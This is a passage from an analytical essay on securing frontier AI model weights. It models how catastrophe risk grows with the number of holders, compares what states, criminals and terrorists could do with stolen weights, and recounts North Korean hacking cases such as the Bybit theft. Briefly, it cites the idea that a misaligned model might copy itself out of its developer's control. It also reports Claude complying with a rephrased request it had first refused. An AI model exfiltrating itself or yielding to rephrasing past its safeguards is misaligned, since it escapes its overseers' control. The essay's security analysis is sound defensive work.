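Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Neuberger's proposal would need new law, at least in California, where SB 53 lets each developer choose its own target. The EU Code comes closer to a requirement, because a signatory whose defences could not stop criminals would miss a goal the Code required it to set.

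## How risk depends on the number of holders

The argument's fourth premise is that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of holders. In the simplest model this follows from arithmetic, but the increase may be large or tiny. The value of partial security depends on how much danger the weaker thieves would add to the danger from a top-tier state.

### The basic model

Let pᵢ be the probability that holder i causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the holders act independently, the probability that none of them does so is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). With n holders, the yearly risk is therefore:

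R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, R is almost equal to their sum. For example, ten holders at 0.1 percent each produce a risk of 0.996 percent, compared with a sum of 1 percent. R levels off as holders are added if their probabilities are large. A new holder with probability p raises the risk by p × (1 − R), because it makes a difference only in years when nobody else would have caused the catastrophe. Ten holders at 30 percent each bring the risk to 97 percent, and an eleventh adds less than one percentage point.

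Keeping a group away from the weights is therefore most valuable when the other holders are fairly safe. If the first thief is certain to cause a catastrophe, stopping a second one does little to reduce the risk.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real actors, so both cases below are invented. In each, one state and 50 small groups would steal the weights from a poorly defended developer. Partial security stops all 50 groups but not the state, and the state does not share the weights it steals.

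| | Careful state, reckless groups | Dangerous state, mostly harmless groups |
|---|---|---|
| State's yearly risk | 0.2% | 10% |
| Each group's yearly risk | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Total yearly risk if all 51 have the weights | 14.1% | 10.4% |
| Total yearly risk if only the state has them | 0.2% | 10% |
| Ten-year risk if all 51 have them | 78% | 67% |
| Ten-year risk if only the state has them | 2% | 65% |

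Partial security removes nearly all of the risk in the first case but lowers it by less than half a percentage point in the second, even though both have the same number of holders. The mix of holders matters more than the number. If the state is dangerous and the groups are mostly harmless, it would take more than a thousand groups to pose as much danger as the state alone.

Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect partial security to cut the yearly risk by about seven percentage points, with almost all of that reduction coming from the first case. Cheap protection against these groups therefore looks worthwhile unless one is quite confident that they are harmless.

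Even imperfect security can reduce the risk. Suppose that, in the case with the careful state, better defences lower each group's chance of getting the weights from 50 percent to 5 percent. The yearly risk then falls from about 7.4 percent to 0.9 percent.

### How long a civilisation would last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. Sotos, a physician, was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He supposes that E people, groups or states each have the means to end civilisation, that each uses it with probability P in any year, and that the first use is final. The probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is:

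C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting the survival probability to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years. Having ten times as many holders therefore shortens the median by the same amount as making each holder ten times as reckless.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization's median survival time to be 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it could be no more than 0.035 percent a year. To see how large E might become in biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If some discovery gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a year, civilization would have a 1 percent chance of ending within about ten years. With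 a million people and a one-in-a-billion chance each, the median survival time would be about 700 years.

Applying the formula to the two invented cases, with catastrophe in place of the end of civilisation, makes the contrast between them starker. Shutting out the reckless groups lengthens the median wait for a catastrophe from under five years to almost 350, while shutting out the harmless ones adds less than four months.

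Sotos's figures for biotechnology are only illustrations. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms than publish on genetic techniques, and his values for P are guesses.

He also considers the objection that no such weapon would go centuries without somebody inventing a defence. In his model a defence lowers E, since fewer people can then do fatal damage. But he expects new kinds of attack to keep appearing, much as hackers keep finding new zero-days, each needing its own defence. Somebody would also have to make each remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and get it to people before the attack takes hold. This is a good answer for pathogens, though it leaves open whether AI would speed up defenders more than attackers.

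Sotos points out that if a single holder is certain to act, it doesn't matter how careful the rest are, so the average risk per holder can mislead. Suppose one of the 50 reckless groups has a yearly risk of 15 percent and the other 49 have none. The total risk hardly changes (15.2 percent rather than 14.1), but a defence that stops the 49 and misses the one now does nothing to reduce it. A group that wants to cause a catastrophe may well try harder and for longer than one that wants money, so the share of attackers a developer stops can overstate the share of the risk it removes.

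### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the best-known account of how a technology becomes dangerous by spreading. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely by default. Devastation means at least 15 percent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default is a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim it is true.

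Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. If the share were exactly one in a million, a random group of 50 people would almost certainly include none of them, while a random group of a million would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Thieves are not a random sample, though, and some may want the weights in order to destroy civilisation.

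Bostrom distinguishes two dangers that resemble the invented cases. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people willing to cause it make devastation extremely likely. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A Type-2a vulnerability exists when a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous harm, for example when the side that strikes first in a nuclear war can expect to win. Keeping weaker actors away from the weights helps with the first danger but not the second.

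How much protection helps also depends on how many holders would have to act to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, and a single release would kill billions. The basic model fits that case, because one reckless group is enough. With easily made bombs, hundreds of people might each have to destroy a city before civilisation fell.

Suppose a catastrophe requires at least two of the reckless groups to act in the same year. Their combined risk is then only about 1 percent with 50 groups and 0.26 percent with 25. Halving the number of groups cuts the risk by about three quarters, compared with roughly half when one group is enough. When harm accumulates in this way, stopping even some of the thieves is worth more than the basic model implies.

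Bostrom is much less hopeful about halving the residual, which he thinks would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. He argues that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one or many thousands. Halving the residual moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, that changes the outcome 5 to 10 percent of the time.

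The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people who have the means, since the risk depends on how many people have both the means and the motive. A serious objection to the basic model is that it treats the holders as independent, even though everyone who steals a given AI model has the same file. If that file doesn't help with making a weapon, none of them can use it to make one.

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the model is capable enough to enable a catastrophe. If it is, each of the 50 groups has a 10 percent chance of causing one in a year, and if it isn't, they have none. Each group's risk is still 0.3 percent, as before, but the total now depends on the number of groups in a very different way:

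| Groups that have the weights | Yearly risk if independent | Yearly risk if the same unknown decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When all the groups depend on the same unknown, stopping 30 of the 50 achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from stopping the last few. This weakens the case for partial security, because the last few are likely to be the most capable. Keeping the number of holders close to zero still makes sense, if a developer can do it. Bostrom says that screening laboratory staff could make a real difference in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only a small group of specialists can use it.

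Holders can also influence one another. Bostrom expects that one attack with an easy weapon would give people everywhere the idea, making each remaining holder more dangerous.

The astronomer Ćirković replied to Bostrom with two proposals that he considers modest: mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie, and deradicalising people so that fewer would use them to cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that deradicalisation would do little good unless it succeeded almost completely. A map might be more useful, because it could show which models' weights most need protecting.

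### Holders who mean well

A holder can do harm without being malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's true value, V, with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

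If the step is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the probability that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the basic model with honest mistakes in place of malice. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the step's true value, V, is −1, p is about 16 percent. The probability that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five. The most optimistic person determines the outcome, even if the group's average judgement is sound.

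One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and one person was enough to cause the harm. With stolen weights, the equivalent might be a holder who sincerely believes everyone should have them and so publishes them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, hold a vote, or demand a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Rival thieves who don't know about each other can't hold a vote, and they may not know how many others there are.

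The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that the unilateralist's curse depends on people naively following their own judgement. A rational person would reason that her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that they saw something she missed. In the post's example, 15 people have impressions that are right 75 percent of the time, and each person who favours the step should take it only about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formula, the probability that somebody takes a harmful step is then about 43 percent, compared with 99 percent if everyone follows a first impression. A majority vote does far better than either approach. Adding more people can raise or lower the risk, depending on how accurate they are and how sure they need to be.

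Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a single city could afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but it seems very unlikely to do so while the rest of the world objects. He makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three. Stolen weights look like a particularly bad case, since a thief is already acting outside the institutions that would restrain him.

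Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored everyone else. One example they give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of those with access to them presumably disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives this objection more weight. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that in the past other pressures held people back too much. Either way, a record of mostly small or reversible experiments is weak evidence about irreversible steps that could kill millions.

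### Holders who protect or restrain others

The basic model includes only the harm that holders do. A holder can also use the AI model to find software flaws before attackers do, or to design vaccines. If such work blocked 80 percent of the attempts by the 50 reckless groups, each group's risk would fall from 0.3 to 0.06 percent, and the total from 14.1 to about 3 percent. Adding a holder could therefore make the world safer.

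This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but it does little to justify tolerating theft, because the developer can let hospitals or software companies use the model as customers without handing over the weights. Theft by a criminal group adds an attacker and usually doesn't add a defender.

A more radical objection is that holders may make one another behave better, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981), he rejects the common view that every new nuclear state raises the chance of war. Six or seven states had nuclear weapons by then, and he thought the weapons had made them cautious, because they might lose everything by starting a war and could gain little. He expected new nuclear states to be cautious too, since weak states have the most reason to fear retaliation, and he concluded that slow spread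 was better than no spread.

In terms of the basic model, each state's probability, pᵢ, falls as the number of holders, n, rises. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) points out that whether the total also falls depends on how much each pᵢ falls. If the number of holders goes from five to ten, for instance, each must become about half as dangerous just to keep the total the same.

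Scott Sagan, another political scientist, answered Waltz in a book that the two wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that the large organisations that control nuclear weapons don't behave like a single rational state. Deterrence is stable only if no state attacks a rival that is still building its first bomb, both sides' weapons can survive a first strike, and there are no accidental or unauthorised launches. Sagan thought military organisations would often fail to meet these conditions unless they were under firm civilian control, which many new nuclear states could not be relied on to maintain. He tested this on the United States first, because its military was highly professional and under strong civilian control, and found problems even there. He compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two states had managed once.

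Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This argument restates the product formula and shows how close to zero the probabilities must be for Waltz to be right. It doesn't refute his view that they are close to zero. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, adds that theories built on the Cold War leave out important features of a world with several regional nuclear rivals.

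Even if Waltz is right about bombs, little of his argument applies to the thieves that partial security is meant to stop. Deterrence depends on governments having cities to lose and being known to be armed, so it doesn't restrain an anonymous gang, and a state that keeps its theft secret deters nobody. Waltz also opposed rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. When he wrote, nuclear weapons had taken 35 years to reach seven states, but a thief can copy a file to dozens of buyers in far less time. His argument is strongest as a reason to worry less about one more government, so it mostly weakens the case for shutting out mid-tier states.

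### Fewer holders and concentrated power

The opposite worry is that having too few holders would be dangerous. A company or government that alone had the most capable model might use it to dominate everyone else, and the fewer rivals it had, the less there would be to stop it.

The basic model can account for this if pᵢ depends on who else has the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sole holder has a 2 percent chance each year of seizing power, while two rivals who watch each other have a 0.5 percent chance each. The second holder halves the risk, from 2 percent to about 1. But adding the 50 reckless groups would raise the total to almost 15 percent a year, so fear of monopoly is a reason to want a few capable rivals, but not to let criminals have the weights.

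Partial security doesn't create a monopoly by itself either. Several developers have frontier models, and under the argument's assumptions a top-tier state may still steal one. Most of the attackers that partial security stops would be poor checks on anyone's power.

A more substantial concern is that a developer guarding its model closely could escape scrutiny of what the model can do and how the company uses it. The American magazine *The Progressive* raised a similar concern about nuclear secrecy in the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff pieced the mechanism together and published it. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it worse to leave nuclear policy to a security elite that the public could not scrutinise. A developer can guard its weights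 and still be scrutinised, however, because outside testers can examine a model's behaviour without taking a copy.

Bostrom considers stopping every member of the apocalyptic residual in a vulnerable world by fitting everybody with a device that films them constantly. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He admits that such surveillance and the strong global governance he also discusses have very serious potential downsides, but he mostly leaves them aside. Protecting weights is a much milder measure, closer to his suggestion that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of everyone being able to buy a machine to make it.

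Keeping the weights with a few providers still gives them power over everyone else, and partial security favors the strongest states because it stops only the smaller ones from stealing the weights. Waltz, in a passage that Sagan quotes, complained that Westerners who feared nuclear weapons in the Third World seemed to view its people "in the old imperial manner". A government could make a similar complaint if it were told that letting it hold the weights is too dangerous, when China or the United States may already have stolen them. Developers can sell such countries access to the model, but they can also cut it off.

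## What states and non-state groups could do with stolen weights

A top-tier state could do far more with a stolen model than a terrorist group could, but it usually has more reason to hold back. How dangerous a stolen copy is depends on what its holder wants, whether they can run the model and use its answers, how much they fear retaliation, and how carefully they would guard the file. The judgements below are rough, because nobody has publicly caught any of these actors with a stolen frontier model.

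| Holder | Wants mass casualties? | Can run the model? | Can use the output? | Fears retaliation? | Would guard its copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier state | Rarely; wants military and economic advantage | Yes, in many copies | Yes, with its own scientists, soldiers and spies | Yes, if others can trace the act | Probably |
| Mid-tier state | Rarely; wants money and the survival of its government | Yes, in fewer copies | In some fields | Yes, though a heavily sanctioned state has less to lose | Probably, unless it needs cash |
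| Criminal group | Seldom; wants money | Yes, on rented machines | Yes, for hacking and fraud | Its members fear arrest | Poorly; it may sell or publish |
| Terrorist group | Some do | If it has funds and technical staff | Usually not well | Often very little | Unclear |
| Lone individual | A very few do | For hours or days at a time | Usually not well | Some expect to die | Unpredictable |

### Why Banerjee worries only about states

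Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he describes as hastily written, goes through the reasons an attacker might have:

- Selling access to the model. He doubts this would pay, since even Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.
- Learning how the developer built it. The weights reveal the architecture but few other secrets, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents.
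- Removing the safeguards, for mass surveillance, terrorism or weapons development.
- Selling the weights to another state. A buyer might pay $100 million or more, but probably less if free models are only a couple of months behind.
- Getting a model that the developer has not released, especially one that speeds up AI research.
- Publishing the weights on principle, as some hacktivists might.

A reader commented that the first two are really reasons not to bother. Banerjee also mentions that a misaligned model might copy itself out without a human thief.

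Banerjee thinks hacktivists and other low-skilled attackers are very unlikely to manage a theft. Even if attacking became so much easier than defending that they could, he would not be concerned about them, because states would be "worse and scarier". He is surely right that if a hobbyist could steal the weights, several governments would already have them. But the hobbyist's copy would still add its own risk, as every holder's does.

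Non-state groups can be a greater threat than states when it comes to mass-casualty terrorism, from which a government has little to gain. A pandemic would kill the government's own citizens too, and other countries could retaliate if they traced the release. The threat of retaliation would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

Deterrence has been less effective at stopping governments from building such weapons. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic's February Risk Report cited credible evidence that secret programmes exist today. A state can also have an accident with a weapon it never means to use. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military plant in 1979 killed at least 66 people.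 Anthropic nonetheless rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, with "substantial uncertainty". A catastrophe would require a well-resourced programme to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it.

### Running a stolen model

Developers of closed models rarely publish what hardware their models need, but Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from China, gives some idea. Moonshot AI, its developer, recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

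That advice is about efficiency, and a patient user can manage with much less hardware. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the chip maker AMD ran them on eight of its own chips. *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set-up guide for the widely used model-running program vLLM, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, or two machines with eight older H200 chips each. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's post, describes getting the model to work on the older chips, though the user had to switch to a different program because of a memory bug in vLLM.

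Renting chips makes this affordable. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median price in November of $4.61 an hour for an H200 and $9.32 for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips. Sixteen H200s would cost about $74 an hour, or $53,000 for a month of continuous use. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $600 an hour, or $430,000 a month. RAND's budget of $1 million for one operation by an OC3 group would pay for the sixteen H200s for a year and a half, while its $10,000 budget for a lone professional would last less than six days.

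But someone who only wants to ask the model questions doesn't need to run the machines day and night. A hundred hours on 16 H200s would cost about $7,400.

Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10 percent of B300 listings and 30 percent of those for the older H100. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. (Criminals may find this less off-putting than most customers do, and some already hijack other people's cloud accounts.)

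A thief would also lack some of the help that users of Kimi K3 had. Moonshot and several other firms prepared software for it, whereas a closed model's weights come with no set-up guide unless the thief also steals the code. Moonshot also trained Kimi K3 to store most of its weights in about four bits each. At 16 bits each, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need three to four times as much memory. A thief could compress a stolen 16-bit model, probably with some loss of quality.

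Renting computing power removes most of the hardware barrier for a competent group that wants to run one copy of a stolen model. It helps much less for anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, whether to read a whole country's messages or to do research. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

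### Terrorists and lone attackers

Anthropic worries that a model could help small groups make a known biological weapon. In February, it said it expected non-experts to need guidance over weeks or months, so it worried most about methods that give lasting access to full-strength answers. It thought the most likely of these was a jailbreak that anyone can find online. The less likely methods included two kinds of theft, in which either the attacker steals the weights or someone else steals them, removes the safeguards and makes the model widely available.

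Anthropic called the second of these unlikely, partly because the thief would have to share the model without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down. This reason is weak because nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them, and Anthropic could not close a service in a country whose government ignored its complaints.

An incident this spring shows why a developer's ability to shut off access matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable models and was exposed without its biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

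Stolen weights may also give a thief capabilities that filters block in the product on sale. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has broader filters. Anthropic restricts Mythos to invited users because of its hacking ability, but anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

Several trials have measured "uplift", which is how much an unguarded model improves on what people can do with the internet alone. In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections. Every participant still made critical errors.

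*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models often did better by themselves, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written tasks.

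The results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. But the AI group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

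Only nine people in that trial finished, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a very large effect is unlikely for those models. The three trials suggest that the models of 2025 were much better at helping people plan than at helping them with hands-on work.

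That was more than a year ago, and models have improved much since. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its older models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current ones. It therefore released Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biology. A thief could run the model without those restrictions, so the case for keeping the weights from terrorists is stronger now than the trials suggest.

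### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical example of a group with money and the will to kill on a huge scale, but too little expertise. By the mid-1990s it had thousands of followers, assets that many estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and its own laboratories, staffed partly by science graduates. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, once using a nearly harmless strain of anthrax, and none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone.

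Aum did more damage with sarin, a nerve gas. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. It had also built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but the plant never worked as planned.

Aum could easily have afforded to run a model the size of Kimi K3. A good model could probably have caught some of its technical mistakes, and groups that fail for lack of expertise have the most to gain from one. But Aum, unlike the novices in the trials, already had trained scientists. It failed partly because of haste, secrecy and a leader whom few members dared to contradict, and a model would not have fixed those problems.

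The threat of punishment did not restrain Aum either. It attacked the subway largely to disrupt a police raid it expected, so fear of the authorities may have brought the attack forward. But few groups have combined Aum's resources with its aims, which is partly why it is famous.

### Criminal groups

Criminal gangs differ from Aum in both skill and intent. Many have the skill to use a stolen model for their own work, hacking and fraud, but they have no wish to kill the people they get money from.

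Stolen weights would certainly help with hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, succeeded in one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the gap is a rough measure of what a thief would gain by stealing a closed model instead of downloading Kimi K3.

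A criminal gang that stole a model's weights could do more harm by carelessly releasing them than by using the model itself. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and put it on a public website to press the victim to pay. If a gang did the same with a frontier model's weights, any terrorist could download them.

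### What a state can do that others cannot

Some of the worst uses of a model require an army, a police force or a very large data centre. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's September report, in which the culprits used Claude through accounts rather than stolen weights.

Anthropic found someone, apparently a Chinese defence researcher, building software that ranked an enemy's radars and missile sites for attack and worked out how to assign jamming aircraft to them. Partway through, the researcher changed the example targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. A gang would have no use for this program because it has no jamming aircraft. States and other groups don't always differ this clearly, though. Anthropic also found a small freelance team, with ties to a Russian university, writing software for drones that could select a person as a target and detonate without a human decision.

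Repression depends even more on the powers of a state. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but Anthropic found that a single office was now producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. A risk model that counts only mass deaths as catastrophes would exclude this kind of repression, and so understates the harm states can do.

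Claude refused some of these requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. It refused another at first but complied when the user rephrased it. A state with stolen weights would face no refusals or bans, and Anthropic would have no record of what it was doing. But these governments and their contractors already got a good deal done with ordinary accounts, so theft would give them secrecy and reliability more than a new ability.

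Biology may be an exception, because the filters there are stricter. In May, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research that could make a virus more dangerous, and scientists planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. It banned the accounts of the operator who resold them access. The operator was back within days, but the filters still applied, whereas they would not apply to a stolen copy.

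States could also use stolen weights to build stronger AI. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it, run it in secret and overtake the developer. This would take a great many chips to run the model and the experiments it proposed, so China could do it far more easily than Iran or North Korea.

Stolen weights would be worth much more to a rival if they came from an internal model that was better than any the developer sold. In February, Anthropic staff gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, but Anthropic was also selling that model, so a rival could get much of the benefit by paying for it.

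A faster race would be dangerous even if neither government wanted to hurt anyone, because each would have less time to test its models and more reason to skip precautions. Anthropic warns that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, and that AI systems with dangerous goals could then cause a catastrophe. Banerjee is right to rank states first if this race is the main concern, and partial security then addresses a secondary problem. But a terrorist group's copy is more worrying than a government's if the main concern is a biological attack, because the government has more to lose.

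## State hackers below the top tier: North Korea and Iran

Countries like North Korea and Iran are the main test of whether partial security can keep out any state. Both have hacked well-defended organisations for years with far fewer resources than China or the United States. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminals and insiders, so it offers no assurance against these two states. But much of their hacking takes no more skill than a good criminal gang has, and SL3 may still stop a fair amount of it.

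### The Bybit theft

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, which is normally offline, and several employees had to sign before anyone could move it. Bybit relied on an outside supplier, Safe, for the signing system, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains, and the hackers attacked Safe. Bybit's investigation found no break-in to its own infrastructure, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

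The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) gives most of the sequence:

1. On 4 February, a developer at Safe downloaded what looked like a stock-trading simulator, probably because someone had tricked him into it. It gave the hackers control of his laptop.
2. He was one of very few staff with high-level access to Safe's systems in Amazon's cloud. The hackers took his session tokens, the temporary keys that a service issues after a successful login, so they never had to pass the second login check.
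3. They explored those systems during his usual working hours, so that their activity would look like his.
4. On 19 February, they added malicious code to Safe's website.
5. On 21 February, Bybit's staff used the site to approve what seemed to be a routine transfer. They were actually signing a different transaction, which handed the money to the hackers.
6. The hackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history.

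Within about two weeks they had converted 83 percent of the money into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets. Bybit and its helpers had frozen 3 percent.

One of Brundage's main proposals for protecting weights is to require several people to approve a transfer, and Bybit already required this. The hackers didn't need to bribe or threaten anyone, because the signers all relied on the same website. The rule would protect weights only if each approver could independently check what they were approving.

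Stealing weights could have taken the hackers longer. A cryptocurrency transfer takes minutes, and the operation lasted 17 days from the compromise of the laptop to the theft. With a daily limit on outgoing data like the one in Brundage's example, they would have needed another 20 days to copy a model, while somebody was looking for them.

Lack of money is unlikely to hold North Korea back. RAND cites a defector's old allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. If that is roughly right, the Bybit theft alone would cover two to four years of it. The FBI (2024) had already blamed the same hackers for stealing $308 million from a Japanese exchange. United Nations experts were also investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion.

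### Fake remote workers

North Korea also gets its people hired. It has thousands of skilled IT workers abroad, mostly in China and Russia, and some earn more than $300,000 a year, according to a Treasury statement that CoinGeek quotes.

A North Korean worker applies for a remote job under a stolen or invented identity. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated one cell and found it using AI in job interviews. After hiring the worker, the employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside many others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls it from abroad, but the employer sees an American connection. Accomplices pass on the salary, and the North Korean government keeps most of it. The U.S. Treasury found that one North Korean company's workers used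 Chinese nationals as banking proxies to hide where the money came from.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts revenue from the fraud at nearly $800 million in 2024, well above the $250 million to $600 million a year that United Nations experts had estimated. One network used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 American companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The workers now also apply for jobs outside IT, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

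Most of these people want a salary, but some also steal data and extort their employers. In 2025, American prosecutors said that somebody in the network with the 80 identities had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

On RAND's scale, getting an agent hired is a method for states, not criminals, and North Korea has done it at so many companies that it clearly belongs with the states on this measure. But RAND's scores are for attacks on one chosen target, while North Korea's agents mostly take whatever jobs they can get. A remote contractor who fixes a company's website is far from having access to a frontier model's weights.

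Such a worker could still be dangerous at an AI developer, because he has some of an insider's access and can call on his country's best hackers.

### Attacks on software and AI companies in 2026

Collins (2026) reports that North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against the tech industry, though that figure can include only attacks that were noticed and traced.

One of them reached OpenAI. On 31 March, hackers slipped malware into Axios, a free software library that developers download more than 100 million times a week. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), who work for Google, attributed the attack to a North Korean group they call UNC1069. The bad versions were available for only three hours, but at the usual rate developers would download Axios nearly two million times in that period. (Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.)

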